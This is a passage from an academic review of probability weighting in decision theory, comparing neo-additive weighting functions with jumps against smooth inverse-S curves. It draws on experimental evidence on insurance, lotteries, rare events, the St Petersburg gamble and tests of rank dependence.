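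An inverse S predicts a steep fall at this point, because the 5% chance of 30 dollars that disappears is an overweighted chance of the best prize. With linear utility, Tversky and Kahneman's curve predicts that q should drop from 50% to 33%. Andreoni and Sprenger therefore reject the inverse S for these choices.

Their data are just as hard to reconcile with the two jumps, a case they do not analyse. In the neo-additive model, for p strictly between zero and one,

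q = 1 − p(1 − θ) + γθ/s,

as long as this is below one. The line has the same slope as under expected utility but lies higher, because the alternative can pay nothing and the original lottery cannot. At p = 1 the formula changes to q = (θ − λ)/s, which is lower than the end of the line by λ(1 − θ)/s. With the usual jumps and linear utility, q falls from 44% at p = 0.95 to 34% at p = 1. The upper jump gives the sure 10 dollars no advantage over the lottery, since 10 dollars is the worst outcome of both.

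The upper jump also mispredicts choices at the other end of the table. Someone with γ = 0.16 and linear utility should prefer a lottery that pays 10 dollars with a 5 or 10% chance, and 30 dollars otherwise, to every alternative on the list, even a 99% chance of 30 dollars, because each alternative adds a risk of getting nothing. On average, students gave up the lottery for about a 95% chance of 30 dollars when the chance of 10 dollars was 5%, and for about a 92% chance when it was 10%. Concave utility makes the discrepancy larger.

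The averages combine two groups. For at least one pair of prizes, 29 of the 76 students (38%) gave the sure smaller prize a higher q than the lottery with a 95% chance of that prize and a 5% chance of something better. Among the other 62%, the relationship was linear all the way to certainty. Violations of dominance occurred in 17.5% of comparisons between the sure prize and the 95% lottery, but in 4.3% of comparisons that did not involve certainty. Andreoni and Sprenger conclude that some people have a separate utility for certain outcomes. A jump in w was meant to avoid the need for this idea, which allows violations of dominance.

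The violations are indirect, however, because nobody chose the sure 10 dollars over the better lottery in a direct comparison. The students also answered the questions for each pair of prizes in order of increasing p, so the sure prize always came last.

The same students gave certainty equivalents for ordinary lotteries that paid either 30 dollars or nothing, and their answers produced the familiar inverse S. Tversky and Kahneman's formula fitted the answers with an exponent of 0.73 and almost linear utility. The students who violated dominance accounted for much of the curvature. An inverse S in these students' certainty equivalents is therefore poor evidence of how they weight probabilities when no sure amount is present.

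### Lines and curves fitted to individuals

Comparisons of fit start from estimated decision weights. In 1999, Gonzalez and Wu estimated a separate weight for each probability without assuming a formula for the curve. They found an inverse S, with large differences between people in both curvature and height. Abdellaoui and colleagues used weights for five probabilities from each of 61 students in Paris, who had first answered the questions needed to estimate their utility functions. The researchers then fitted two functions with two parameters each. One was a straight line with jumps at the endpoints, and the other was the curve described earlier, which has separate parameters for bend and height.

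For gains, the line fitted better for 43 students and the curve for 18. For losses the result was almost reversed, with 22 for the line and 39 for the curve. Most of these differences were too small to count:

| | Line significantly better | Curve significantly better | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 16 | 9 | 36 |
| Losses | 5 | 18 | 38 |

Abdellaoui and colleagues point out that three of the five probabilities were 25, 50 and 75%, which favours a straight line. But the result reversed for losses with the same five probabilities, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The neo-additive model does not explain why people should have jumps for gains and a curve for losses.

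A function that describes one set of answers may still predict other choices badly. Wang (2017), in *Essays on Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, asked 48 students in Nottingham for certainty equivalents of lotteries with probabilities of 20, 40, 60 and 80%, and used the results for 47 of them to predict their choices in 96 pairs of lotteries. This table gives the percentage of correct predictions, where "moderate" choices involve only probabilities from 20 to 80%:

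| Function and data used to estimate it | All choices | Moderate | More extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, from certainty equivalents | 52.0 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Prelec's curve, from certainty equivalents | 52.3 | 58.0 | 47.5 |
| Log-odds curve, from certainty equivalents | 51.1 | 57.9 | 48.0 |
| Line, from moderate choices | 62.6 | 64.3 | 62.3 |
| Prelec's curve, from moderate choices | 66.7 | 65.7 | 67.0 |
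| Log-odds curve, from moderate choices | 69.2 | 71.2 | 68.3 |

Tossing a coin would predict half the choices correctly, so the functions estimated from certainty equivalents were almost useless, and they did worst where the line and the curves differ most. The functions estimated from choices did better, and there the curves clearly beat the line. (The high figures for moderate choices are partly a matter of course, since the functions were fitted to those same choices.)

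The shape of the functions also depended on the task. When Wang estimated them from certainty equivalents, most students had an inverse S, whichever formula Wang used. When Wang estimated them from choices between lotteries, the median curves were close to an ordinary S, and the median line lay below the diagonal throughout. A count based only on certainty equivalents, such as the 38 of 40 people with a slope below 1 in Tversky and Fox's study, therefore does not apply to choices in general.

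### Between the last measurement and the end of the scale

Wang's median line from certainty equivalents has an intercept of 0.26 at probability zero, whereas the median line for gains in Paris has an intercept of 0.08. If these intercepts were jumps, the students in Nottingham would give even the smallest chance of winning more than twice the weight that the students in Paris gave to a 5% chance. The higher intercept more likely comes from extending the line too far, because the lowest probability tested in Nottingham was 20%, which had a median weight of 0.36.

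The Paris data start at 5%, but the problem remains. The next table compares the median weights for gains with the line and the curve, using the median parameters that Abdellaoui and colleagues estimated for each:

| Probability | Median weight | Line with jumps | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | – | 0.081 | 0.014 |
| 1% | – | 0.088 | 0.048 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.118 | 0.112 |
| 25% | 0.26 | 0.270 | 0.264 |
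| 50% | 0.42 | 0.460 | 0.407 |
| 75% | 0.63 | 0.650 | 0.589 |
| 95% | 0.79 | 0.802 | 0.825 |
| 99% | – | 0.832 | 0.925 |
| 99.9% | – | 0.839 | 0.978 |

At 5% the line and the curve differ by only 0.006, while the middle half of the students had weights from 0.05 to 0.16, so no realistic number of questions at 5% would separate the two functions. At 1% the difference is 0.04. With linear utility, a 1% chance of $1,000 would be worth $88 on the line and $48 on the curve. Careful measurements at 1% and 99% could therefore distinguish this line from this curve.

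For the reason Webb gave, they could not rule out a continuous function that follows the line down to 1% and then falls steeply to zero. For a person with the median weights, the five measurements limit the lower jump to 0.11 and the upper jump to 0.21. A further measurement of 0.088 at 1% would lower the first limit only to 0.088.

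## Insurance, lotteries and very unlikely events

Lottery prizes and natural disasters often have probabilities far below 1 or 5%, the lowest that most experiments test. Jumps in the weighting function matter most in this range. They can explain why people gamble and buy insurance at bad odds, but they also imply that people would pay more for tiny chances than almost anyone actually would.

### Buying both insurance and a lottery ticket

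Many people pay more than the expected value for both insurance and lottery tickets. Concave utility can explain why they buy insurance, but it makes lottery tickets less attractive. Chateauneuf and colleagues show that a neo-additive weighting function accounts for the same person buying both, even if her utility is concave.

Suppose she has 100,000 dollars and a 1% chance of losing 20,000 of it. The expected loss is 200 dollars, and an insurer charges 300 for full cover. If she stays uninsured, the loss is her worst outcome and has a weight of γ + 0.01s, or 0.1677 with the usual λ = 0.07, γ = 0.16 and s = 0.77. With linear utility she would pay up to 0.1677 × 20,000 = 3,354 dollars, so she buys the policy. In general, she insures against a loss L of probability p at any premium q for which

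pL ≤ q < (γ + sp)L.

The left side means that the insurer at least covers the expected loss. Premiums above the expected loss can meet both conditions if p is below γ/(λ + γ), here about 70%. Concave utility strengthens her preference for insurance, because being uninsured is then no better for her than a sure loss of (γ + sp)L, the weighted average of her possible losses.

She now has 99,700 dollars for certain and considers a ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of a million dollars. Its expected value is a tenth of a cent. Write y for her wealth, M for the prize and t for the price. Because the prize has a weight of at least λ, she buys the ticket if

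λ[u(y + M − t) − u(y)] > (1 − λ)[u(y) − u(y − t)].

As the price falls towards zero, so does the right side, while the left side approaches λ[u(y + M) − u(y)], which is positive for any increasing utility function. A cheap enough ticket therefore attracts her however concave her utility is. The organiser can then make the ticket as unfair as he likes by lowering the chance of winning, since λ does not depend on it. (Raising the prize at a fixed price does not always work, because a concave utility function can have an upper limit.)

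With logarithmic utility, she would pay up to about 16,400 dollars for this ticket. Even with a relative risk aversion of 10, she would pay up to about 800 dollars. Under expected utility, someone this risk-averse would refuse a coin toss on which she could lose 7,400 dollars, however large the prize.

Chateauneuf and colleagues also assume that γ is larger than λ, as most estimates suggest, but neither purchase depends on this. Buying the insurance depends on the upper jump, and buying the ticket depends on the lower one.

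However, the policy must remove the loss completely. If the insurer fails to pay one claim in a hundred, the loss is still her worst outcome and keeps its extra weight of 0.16. With linear utility, the policy is then worth only 152 dollars, which is less than the expected loss and 95% less than before. People dislike such policies, but much less than this calculation implies. *Valuing Insurance Against Small probability risks* (Mankaï, Marchand and Le, 2024) cites a 1997 study by Wakker and others in which the risk of not being paid lowered willingness to pay by roughly 20%.

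### The price of a one-in-a-billion chance

With λ = 0.07 and linear utility, a one-in-a-billion chance of 1,000 dollars is worth 70 dollars, although its expected value is a ten-thousandth of a cent. If the chance shrinks to one in a trillion, the value falls by less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. An organiser could sell a billion people one ticket each for 60 dollars and collect 60 billion dollars for a single prize of 1,000. None of them would pay a cent for a second ticket, because the first already makes the prize possible.

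One defence is that the extra weight applies to the best outcome a person faces overall, not to the best outcome of each ticket. Anyone who might get 1,000 dollars in some other way should then pay almost nothing for a chance to win that amount. But the same reasoning applies to real lotteries, so it also weakens the explanation of why people buy tickets.

When probabilities are known, the jump at zero, λ, cannot exceed the weight of any positive probability. If someone with linear utility will pay at most a cent for some positive chance of 1,000 dollars, her λ is at most 0.00001, which rules out a jump of 0.07 in her weighting function. But when events have no stated probabilities, she may still ignore some remote possibilities and give others far more weight than their probability justifies. In that case, a single λ cannot describe how she weights every possible event.

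### How people respond to remote losses

*Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993) reports experiments in which people bid real money for insurance against a loss of 4 dollars, with probabilities of loss from 1 to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid much more than the expected 4 cents. In a second experiment, with a 1% chance of losing 40 dollars, the same split persisted through 50 rounds.

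With the usual jumps, everyone should have bid about 6.70 dollars to avoid the 40-dollar loss, or about 3.10 dollars if losses have their own weighting function with the same jumps. The high bidders may fit this prediction, but those who bid zero do not. An average over both groups can look like moderate overweighting even if no individual bidder overweights the probability moderately.

The split persists when the stakes are larger. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an experiment with large sums and very small probabilities, in which many people would pay nothing for insurance and many others would pay a surprisingly large amount. When the probabilities were ambiguous, fewer people refused to pay, and those willing to pay offered more.

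A test that holds the expected loss constant is especially hard on jumps. This table shows the highest premium that a person with linear utility would pay when the expected loss is always 100 dollars:

| Probability of loss | Size of loss | Usual jumps | Prelec's curve (exponent 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 237 | 207 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,677 | 490 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 16,077 | 1,116 |
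| 0.001% | 10,000,000 | 1,600,077 | 5,622 |

Both functions imply that insurance becomes more attractive as the loss becomes larger and less likely. *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2005) shows that, under the standard smooth curves, people insure fully against sufficiently unlikely losses, even when premiums are unfair and there are fixed costs.

Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found the opposite in 1978. According to al-Nowaihi and Dhami, Kunreuther's group varied the probability while keeping the expected loss constant, and offered fair, unfair and subsidised premiums. In each case, far fewer people bought insurance when the probability was below a certain level. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports a similar preference in laboratory studies and suggests two explanations. People may ignore probabilities below some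 threshold, or their utility may be convex for losses, so that a loss a hundred times as large is less than a hundred times as bad. The usual degree of convexity is too small to offset a jump. With Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88, the premium of 16,077 dollars in the table falls only to about 12,500 dollars.

Mankaï and colleagues combined 38 studies of insurance against material losses with probabilities of 5% or less. On average, people were willing to pay 87% of the expected loss. About 71% of the study averages were below the expected loss, and 14% were more than twice the expected loss. With linear utility, the usual jumps predict that people will pay at least four times the expected loss throughout this range, or 2.2 times with a separate weighting function for losses. The average was much higher in experiments (146% of the expected loss) than in surveys (64%), but even the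 experimental average is below these predictions.

Many of the surveys did not state a probability, so low answers may reflect what people believed about the risk. The same problem affects field data. Kunreuther's team found that many homeowners in the flood- and earthquake-prone areas it studied bought too little insurance, and suspected that most had never considered how they would recover from a disaster. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, explain such neglect without probability weighting. If finding the true probability takes effort, an expected-utility maximiser may not bother, and may therefore miss insurance offered on good terms. This explanation cannot account for zero bids in experiments that state the probability.

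al-Nowaihi and Dhami also cite drivers who run red lights. In Israel this saved at most about a minute, and by one calculation a risk-neutral driver should refuse if a slight injury costs as little as 0.9 days. But drivers may overrate their skill, and nearly every time they run a light, nothing happens.

### Rare events that people learn from experience

In a common experiment on learning from experience, a person draws from two boxes with unknown contents as often as she likes, without winning or losing anything, and then makes one choice that counts. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, analysed about 45,000 such choices and 31,000 choices between lotteries with stated probabilities.

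In one early experiment, 64% of people accepted a sure loss of 3 to avoid a 10% chance of losing 32 when they read the probabilities, but 28% did so when they learned about the options by drawing outcomes from boxes. With gains, 48% preferred a 10% chance of 32 to a sure 3 after reading the probabilities, compared with 20% after drawing. Across the studies that let people draw freely, rare outcomes influenced choices less when people learned from experience than when they read descriptions. The difference was about 20 percentage points when one option was certain, but by one of the two measures it almost disappeared when both options were risky.

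Small samples are the largest cause. The median person drew 20 times in total, and in 36% of cases people missed at least one possible outcome. Someone who draws seven times from a box has a 48% chance of missing an outcome with a probability of 10%. If she misses it, she has no reason to think it is possible, so she will give it no weight even if her λ is large. Another person with the same λ who sees it once may give it too much weight. A jump that applies only to events people consider possible can therefore lead some people to neglect an unlikely event and others to overweight it.

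Sampling does not fully explain the gap. When Wulff and colleagues looked at cases in which the frequencies people saw were within 10% of the true probabilities, the gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data. Among analyses that fitted weighting functions to choices from experience, 14 found that people overweight rare events and 12 found that they underweight them.

The evidence is much more consistent for stated probabilities. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates from 166 papers and found an average sensitivity parameter of 0.68, where 1 means no insensitivity. They excluded choices from experience, for which many studies have found S-shaped rather than inverse S-shaped weighting.

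When people choose repeatedly and see the result each time, they tend to act as if they underweight events with a probability below 20%, according to *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*. Ido Erev describes this behaviour as a belief that "it won't happen to me". The high bids in McClelland and colleagues' experiment persisted over 50 rounds, but that is little experience of a 1% risk, because a person has a 61% chance of getting through 50 independent rounds without a loss.

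### Ways to give tiny chances less weight

The neo-additive model allows a person to treat some possible events as null. A homeowner who considers a flood impossible pays nothing for insurance, while a neighbour with the same λ and γ who considers it possible pays a great deal. This explains the split in the data only after the fact, because the model does not predict which events people will dismiss. The explanation also fails for the billion-ticket lottery, because the union of any two null events must also be null. If every ticket's win were null, the event that some ticket wins would be null too, but that event is certain. A person who treats all the tickets alike therefore cannot treat any ticket's win as null.

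Ignoring every chance below some threshold solves this problem, but it moves the jump in w from probability zero to the threshold. Suppose w is zero up to a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each ticket offers a 1 in 10,000 chance of the same 1,000-dollar prize. Ten tickets together are worth nothing to her, and the eleventh adds about 71 dollars. She also places no value on a better chance that is still below the threshold, so one lottery can dominate another without being worth more to her.

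A threshold also makes choices depend on the period over which people consider a risk. A 1% yearly chance of a flood amounts to 26% over thirty years. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, suggest that giving people the long-run figure could encourage them to insure, although it is uncertain how long the effect lasts. If there is a jump but no threshold, the yearly figure should work better, because the extra weight of 0.16 would count in each of thirty yearly decisions but only once in a single decision about the whole period.

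al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010), in *Composite Prospect Theory*, propose a continuous alternative. Their composite function joins three Prelec curves with different values of α and β. The middle curve has an α below 1 and the usual inverse S. The outer curves have an α above 1, which makes them flat at zero and at one. As p approaches zero, w(p)/p also approaches zero, so the person practically ignores the tiniest chances. The function always increases, so it respects stochastic dominance.

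For example, the middle curve could have α = 0.65 and β = 1, with a curve with α = 2 and β = 0.0736 replacing it below a probability of 1 in 1,000, where the two meet. The weight on a 1 in 10,000 chance then falls from 0.0145 to 0.0019, so the chance is still overweighted. Underweighting begins below about 1.3 in a million. The one-in-a-billion chance of 1,000 dollars, worth 77 cents on the original curve, is now worth practically nothing.

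If one weighting function covers all outcomes, it must be flat near one for people to neglect unlikely worst outcomes. The flat part also removes the certainty effect for the smallest risks, which is where a jump at one would make that effect strongest. The function can still produce Allais's choices, provided the flat part begins above 99%.

The composite function has six parameters instead of two, and the axiom behind it applies only within separate ranges of probability. It also describes only people who neglect remote risks. Others, as al-Nowaihi and Dhami acknowledge, concentrate on the size of a loss, and describing them requires a different function. Rablen (2023), in *Loss Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function*, notes that the slope of the standard formulas at probability zero can be either infinite or zero, depending on a parameter. Different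 parameters could thus represent the two groups, but a standard curve with zero slope at zero is an ordinary S, so it cannot describe someone who ignores remote chances, overweights a 5% chance and underweights a 95% chance.

### The St Petersburg gamble

Weights near zero also determine the value of the St Petersburg lottery, whose prizes double as their probabilities halve. Smooth inverse S curves give it a finite value with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, but not with the less concave functions that researchers usually estimate. Near zero, Tversky and Kahneman's curve is close to p^0.61. With their utility function, x^0.88, doubling the prize multiplies its utility by 2^0.88, while halving its probability divides its weight by only about 2^0.61. Each prize therefore adds more to the lottery's value than the one before, and the total is infinite.

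With this curve, a power utility function gives a finite value only if its exponent is below 0.61. Under expected utility, the value is finite for any exponent below 1. Prelec's inverse S curve gives an infinite value for every positive exponent, because it falls more slowly than any power of p as p approaches zero. al-Nowaihi and Dhami credit Pavlo Blavatskyy with showing in 2005 that the paradox returns under cumulative prospect theory.

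No casino could pay unlimited prizes, but a cap does not make these valuations reasonable. Suppose the largest prize is 2³⁰ dollars, or about 1.07 billion. With linear utility, the lottery is worth the following amounts:

| Weighting function | Value in dollars |
|---|---|
| None (expected value) | 31 |
| Composite function from the example | 205 |
| Tversky and Kahneman's curve | 10,700 |
| Prelec's curve (exponent 0.65) | 1,150,000 |
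| Jumps of 0.07 and 0.16 | 75,000,000 |

The composite function would give the same 205 dollars without a cap, because near zero it falls faster than any power of p. That amount is still about fifty times the 4 dollars that people usually offer. Most of it comes from probabilities between about 1 in 500 and 1 in 65,000, which the function still overweights.

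## Whether the pattern shows rank-dependent weighting

Most estimates of the inverse S come from lotteries with two outcomes, often a prize or nothing. Researchers can use these lotteries to measure how much weight people give to a prize with a given probability, but not to test whether that weight depends on the prize's rank, because theories with and without rank dependence use the same formula for two outcomes. Lotteries with three outcomes can distinguish between these theories. The best-known experiment with such lotteries found no effect of rank, but defenders of prospect theory dispute its methods.

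### One formula for several theories

Suppose a lottery pays x with probability p and a smaller amount y otherwise. In rank-dependent utility its value is

w(p)u(x) + [1 − w(p)]u(y).

The prospect theory of 1979 treats y as a sure gain and weights only what the lottery can add to it:

u(y) + w(p)[u(x) − u(y)].

Multiplying out the brackets gives the first formula again. *Separable prospect theory* weights each outcome by w of its own probability, so the value is w(p)u(x) + w(1 − p)u(y). If y is zero and u(0) = 0, this also equals the first formula.

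With three outcomes X > Y > Z and probabilities p, q and r, the theories disagree:

| Theory | Weight of Y | Weight of Z |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-dependent utility | w(p + q) − w(p) | 1 − w(p + q) |
| Prospect theory of 1979 | w(q) | 1 − w(p) − w(q) |
| Separable prospect theory | w(q) | w(r) |

Kahneman and Tversky did not write out the 1979 formula for three gains. The table follows the version in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment* (Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues, 2020), which is based on the verbal description in the 1979 article.

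Data from lotteries that pay a prize or nothing do not determine the size of the jumps. Abdellaoui and colleagues point out that w(p)u(x) and any positive power of it fit such data equally well. For example, jumps of 0.07 at zero and 0.16 at one with linear utility fit as well as jumps of 0.26 and 0.08 with square-root utility, if w between the jumps is also replaced by its square root. Lotteries with two different positive prizes remove this ambiguity.

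### Betweenness instead of weights

Preferences satisfy *betweenness* if any mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either of them. The indifference curves in the probability triangle are then straight, as under expected utility, but they need not be parallel. *Prospect Theory in Betweenness Form for Binary Lotteries* (2025) shows that theories that assume betweenness can reproduce the inverse S without a weighting function.

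The argument uses the log-odds curve, which is almost indistinguishable from Tversky and Kahneman's. Let c be the certainty equivalent of the two-outcome lottery, and write g for the curve's exponent. Then

[u(c) − u(y)] / [u(x) − u(c)] = w(p) / [1 − w(p)] = δ[p/(1 − p)]^g.

Raising both sides to the power 1/g and rearranging gives

(1 − p)[u(c) − u(y)]^(1/g) = pδ^(1/g)[u(x) − u(c)]^(1/g).

The probabilities are now plain multipliers. The person compares each outcome with c, and because 1/g is greater than 1, large gaps count more than proportionally, so an unlikely prize far above c has a strong influence. With g = 0.69, δ = 0.77 and linear utility, a 5% chance of $100 is worth $9.17 under either description.

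According to the working paper, a betweenness model fits Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 data even better than prospect theory does, so those data contain no evidence of probability weighting. Betweenness allows only the log-odds curves for two-outcome lotteries in general. It does not allow a straight line with two jumps, so firm evidence of jumps would count against it. But the two shapes are hard to tell apart at the probabilities used in the 1992 experiment.

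### A trade-off between two outcomes

Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, tested for rank-dependent weighting by changing one of three payoffs and measuring the trade-off between the other two. Their test is a quantitative version of a method Wakker described in 2001, in which an outcome common to both options changes rank relative to another outcome.

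Each lottery had a 30% chance of $24, a chance of $18 and a chance of X. The experimenters raised the $24 to $29 and asked how far the $18 would have to fall to make the new lottery as good as the old one. For small changes, this *equalizing reduction* is proportional to the weight of the $24 divided by the weight of the $18.

X was $30, $32 or $34 in some questions and $19, $21 or $23 in others. The worst outcome was always $18, so its weight doesn't change. When X drops below $24, $24 becomes the best outcome, and under rank-dependent utility its weight changes from w(p + 0.3) − w(p) to w(0.3), where p is the probability of X. The equalizing reduction should then change by the same percentage as that weight, but it should stay the same if weights don't depend on rank.

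The participants came from Stanford's pool of experimental subjects, and the main analysis uses 143 of them. They also gave certainty equivalents for two-outcome lotteries, which produced a typical inverse S with an exponent of 0.715 in Tversky and Kahneman's formula. The table compares the average reductions with what that curve implies, and with what jumps of 0.07 and 0.16 imply:

| Chances of X, 24 and 18 | Reduction, X above 24 | Reduction, X below 24 | Observed change | Smooth curve | Two jumps |
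|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | $9.28 | $9.02 | −3% | +25% | +30% |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | $4.34 | $4.31 | −1% | +60% | +30% |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | $2.56 | $2.63 | +3% | +42% | +30% |

None of the observed changes differs significantly from zero. For the middle row, the median person's reduction did not change at all.

The result could mean that ranks do not matter, or that the participants weight probabilities almost linearly. To rule out the second possibility, Bernheim and Sprenger held the ranks fixed and varied the probabilities. Under rank-dependent utility, the resulting answers imply that w is about 19% less steep between 40% and 70% than between 70% and 90%. The unchanged reductions imply that w is equally steep in both ranges, so no single weighting function can fit both results.

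The same calculation, applied to the averages in the table, makes w about twice as steep between 90 and 100% as between 40 and 90%. Taken alone, this would suggest a jump or a steep bend near certainty. If weights don't depend on rank, it means instead that people give a 10% chance of the lowest outcome more weight per percentage point than a 60% chance.

### What the test says about jumps

In the neo-additive model, a change of rank matters only if it changes which outcome is best or worst. With three outcomes, any change of rank does this. When X drops below 24, the outcome 24 gains the lower jump, and its weight rises from 0.231 to 0.301 regardless of the probability of X. The experiment therefore tests the lower jump directly. The largest increase consistent with the data is about 7%, which corresponds to a lower jump of less than 0.02.

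The main experiment does not test the upper jump, because 18 is always the worst outcome. Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, closed this gap by also letting X fall below 18. They recruited 697 people online and divided them among seven versions of the experiment, all with chances of 40%, 30% and 30%. In the first version X was 3, 22 or 31 dollars. The predictions in this table assume linear utility, and the bottom row scales all answers to a 5-dollar increase:

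| | X lowest | X in the middle | X highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Prospect theory of 1979, Tversky and Kahneman's curve | $5.00 | $5.11 | $5.11 |
| Rank-dependent utility, Tversky and Kahneman's curve | $10.24 | $3.41 | $1.76 |
| Rank-dependent utility, jumps of 0.07 and 0.16 | $6.52 | $3.85 | $2.95 |
| Betweenness, log-odds curve | $9.86 | $3.69 | $1.89 |
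| Observed, first version | $4.25 | $4.27 | $4.35 |
| Observed, all seven versions | $4.47 | $4.34 | $4.39 |

With the usual upper jump, the reduction should rise by 69% when X becomes the worst outcome, because the 18 then loses the extra weight of 0.16. The reduction rose by only 3%, and given the margin of error, the upper jump could be at most about 0.02.

The betweenness model, which the 2025 working paper offers as an alternative to probability weighting, fails here by about as much as rank-dependent utility with a smooth curve. It has no ranks, but an outcome's influence depends on its distance from the certainty equivalent, which changes with X. Two-outcome lotteries determine the model completely, so it has no free parameter to fit the flat pattern. The paper may still be right that Tversky and Kahneman's data do not require probability weighting.

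These experiments cannot show whether ranks matter between the extremes, where models with jumps and models with smooth curves make different predictions. Testing this requires lotteries with at least four outcomes. Suppose a lottery has a 10% chance of 60 dollars, a 10% chance of 10 dollars and a 40% chance of each of two amounts in between. If the two middle amounts swap ranks, the neo-additive model predicts no change in their weights, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's curve implies that the weight of the amount that drops from second to third rises by 24%.

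### Small stakes and shortcuts

Abdellaoui and colleagues argue that the 2020 experiment measured shortcuts rather than preferences. Each person faced 980 choices, most between nearly identical lotteries. By thinking carefully, they could gain only a few dollars, with a probability of 30%, and only if the experimenters picked that question for payment. X was the same in both options and always appeared in the left-hand column, so people could ignore it. Anyone who did so would give the same answer whatever the rank of X.

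Two earlier studies tried to prevent such shortcuts, and both found that ranks matter. In 1997, Elke Weber and Britt Kirsner asked participants for prices instead of choices. In 2007, Enrico Diecidue, Wakker and Marcel Zeelenberg used larger payoff differences and a visual display, although their events had no stated probabilities. The 2007 study also found that weights changed when ranks did not, which no rank-dependent theory allows.

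Bernheim and Sprenger had anticipated the objection that people might ignore X. In a supplementary experiment, they raised X and lowered both other payoffs so that the two options had no outcome in common, and again found no effect of rank. The 2022 study instead made X differ by a dollar between the options. The averages over all seven versions were then $4.38, $4.34 and $4.32. People also drew from each distribution 18 times beforehand to become familiar with the probabilities, and in six of the seven versions they named an amount instead of working through a long list.

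A stronger objection concerns the stakes. Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, notes that the 2022 study mostly multiplied the payoffs without increasing the differences between the options, and that only those differences give people a reason to think carefully. One version with real payments raised the difference from 5 to 20 dollars, and Wakker sees signs of rank dependence there.

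The signs are the opposite of what an inverse S predicts, however. In that version the scaled reduction fell from $4.07 to $3.52 when the $24 outcome (now $96) became the best one, a drop of about two standard errors. A positive lower jump predicts a rise. Pessimism, or a convex w, would explain the fall, but it also predicts a larger reduction when X becomes the worst outcome, and the reduction stayed almost the same, at $3.42. With so many comparisons, one difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

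Abdellaoui and colleagues acknowledge that moving an outcome from the middle to the best rank usually has a weak effect, and that several studies found the effect reversed. They also cite 1996 work by Michael Birnbaum and William McIntosh, in which outcomes lost weight when they moved from the middle to either extreme. That result contradicts both jumps and the smooth inverse S. The weak effect at the top may help defend rank dependence in general, but it does not help the case for the lower jump, which should appear when an outcome moves from the middle to the best rank.

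Bernheim and Sprenger replied in 2023 that their evidence of nonlinearity comes only from the equalizing reductions, not from the fitted utility and weighting functions that their critics consider unidentified. In *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)*, Wakker (2024) concedes that he had overlooked this but maintains his other objections.

### The cost of giving up ranks

The flat reductions fit separable prospect theory and the 1979 version, but both theories have trouble with lotteries with many outcomes. Wakker considers a lottery with a 1% chance of nothing and a 1% chance of each of 99 slightly different prizes, all just above 1 dollar. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a theory without rank dependence values this lottery at 6.90 dollars, over six times its highest prize. A jump at probability zero makes the overvaluation worse, because the jump is added once for each prize.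 With λ = 0.07, s = 0.77 and linear utility, the lottery would be worth about 7.70 dollars.

Bernheim and Sprenger tested a mild form of this prediction. They split one outcome of a two-outcome lottery into two equally likely outcomes, one slightly above the original and one slightly below it. If weights don't depend on rank, the split should make the certainty equivalent rise suddenly, because the two smaller probabilities together get more weight than the original one. Rank-dependent weighting predicts almost no change, whether or not the weighting function has jumps. The certainty equivalent fell suddenly. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike lotteries with more outcomes, but Wakker counts nine papers in which people mostly preferred the version with more outcomes and only three, including theirs, in which people mostly avoided it.

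Wakker acknowledges that for lotteries with up to about four outcomes, some studies find that weights that ignore rank fit the data as well as weights that depend on it. Rank-dependent utility is therefore favored in large part because it respects stochastic dominance, which is a reason to use the theory but not evidence that people weight outcomes by rank.

### Choice lists and the measured shape

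The usual way of measuring certainty equivalents can create apparent jumps at probabilities zero and one. In Bernheim and Sprenger's experiment, people compared a chance of winning $25 with sure amounts that fell from $25 to $0 in steps of $1. Someone who switches at a random row will have an average certainty equivalent of $12.50, whatever the chance of winning.

Suppose a person values lotteries at their expected value but answers at random a fifth of the time. Her average answer for a 5% chance of 25 dollars is 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 12.50 = 3.50 dollars, or 14% of the prize. For a 95% chance it is 21.50 dollars, or 86%. At probability p, her measured weight is 0.10 + 0.80p, a straight line that seems to have a jump of 0.10 at each end. A person who always moves her answer a fifth of the way towards the middle of the list produces the same line.

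A pull towards the middle of the list cannot fully explain the usual estimates, because it would make the line cross the diagonal at one half, whereas most estimates cross it near one third. Something else, such as concave utility, would also have to lower the valuations. Tversky and Kahneman reported medians, on which occasional random answers have little effect, although a pull that everyone shares would shift them. Experimenters could distinguish such a pull from a true jump by changing the range of the list. If the sure amounts stopped at 15 dollars instead of 25, a pull towards the middle would lower the valuation of a 5% chance, but the valuation would stay the same if the jump were real.

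Results from other methods give some support to the suspicion. In both Wang's experiment and Andreoni and Sprenger's, the inverse S found with certainty equivalents did not appear when the same students compared lotteries with each other. Andreoni and Sprenger's students worked through lists in both tasks, so the comparison with a sure amount may matter as much as the list.

The list format does not explain why rank had no effect. A tendency to choose near the middle of a list would shrink a change of 30 or 60%, but it would remove the change entirely only if people ignored the question, and they responded strongly to the probabilities on the same lists. The reductions varied just as little with rank when people named amounts instead of using lists.

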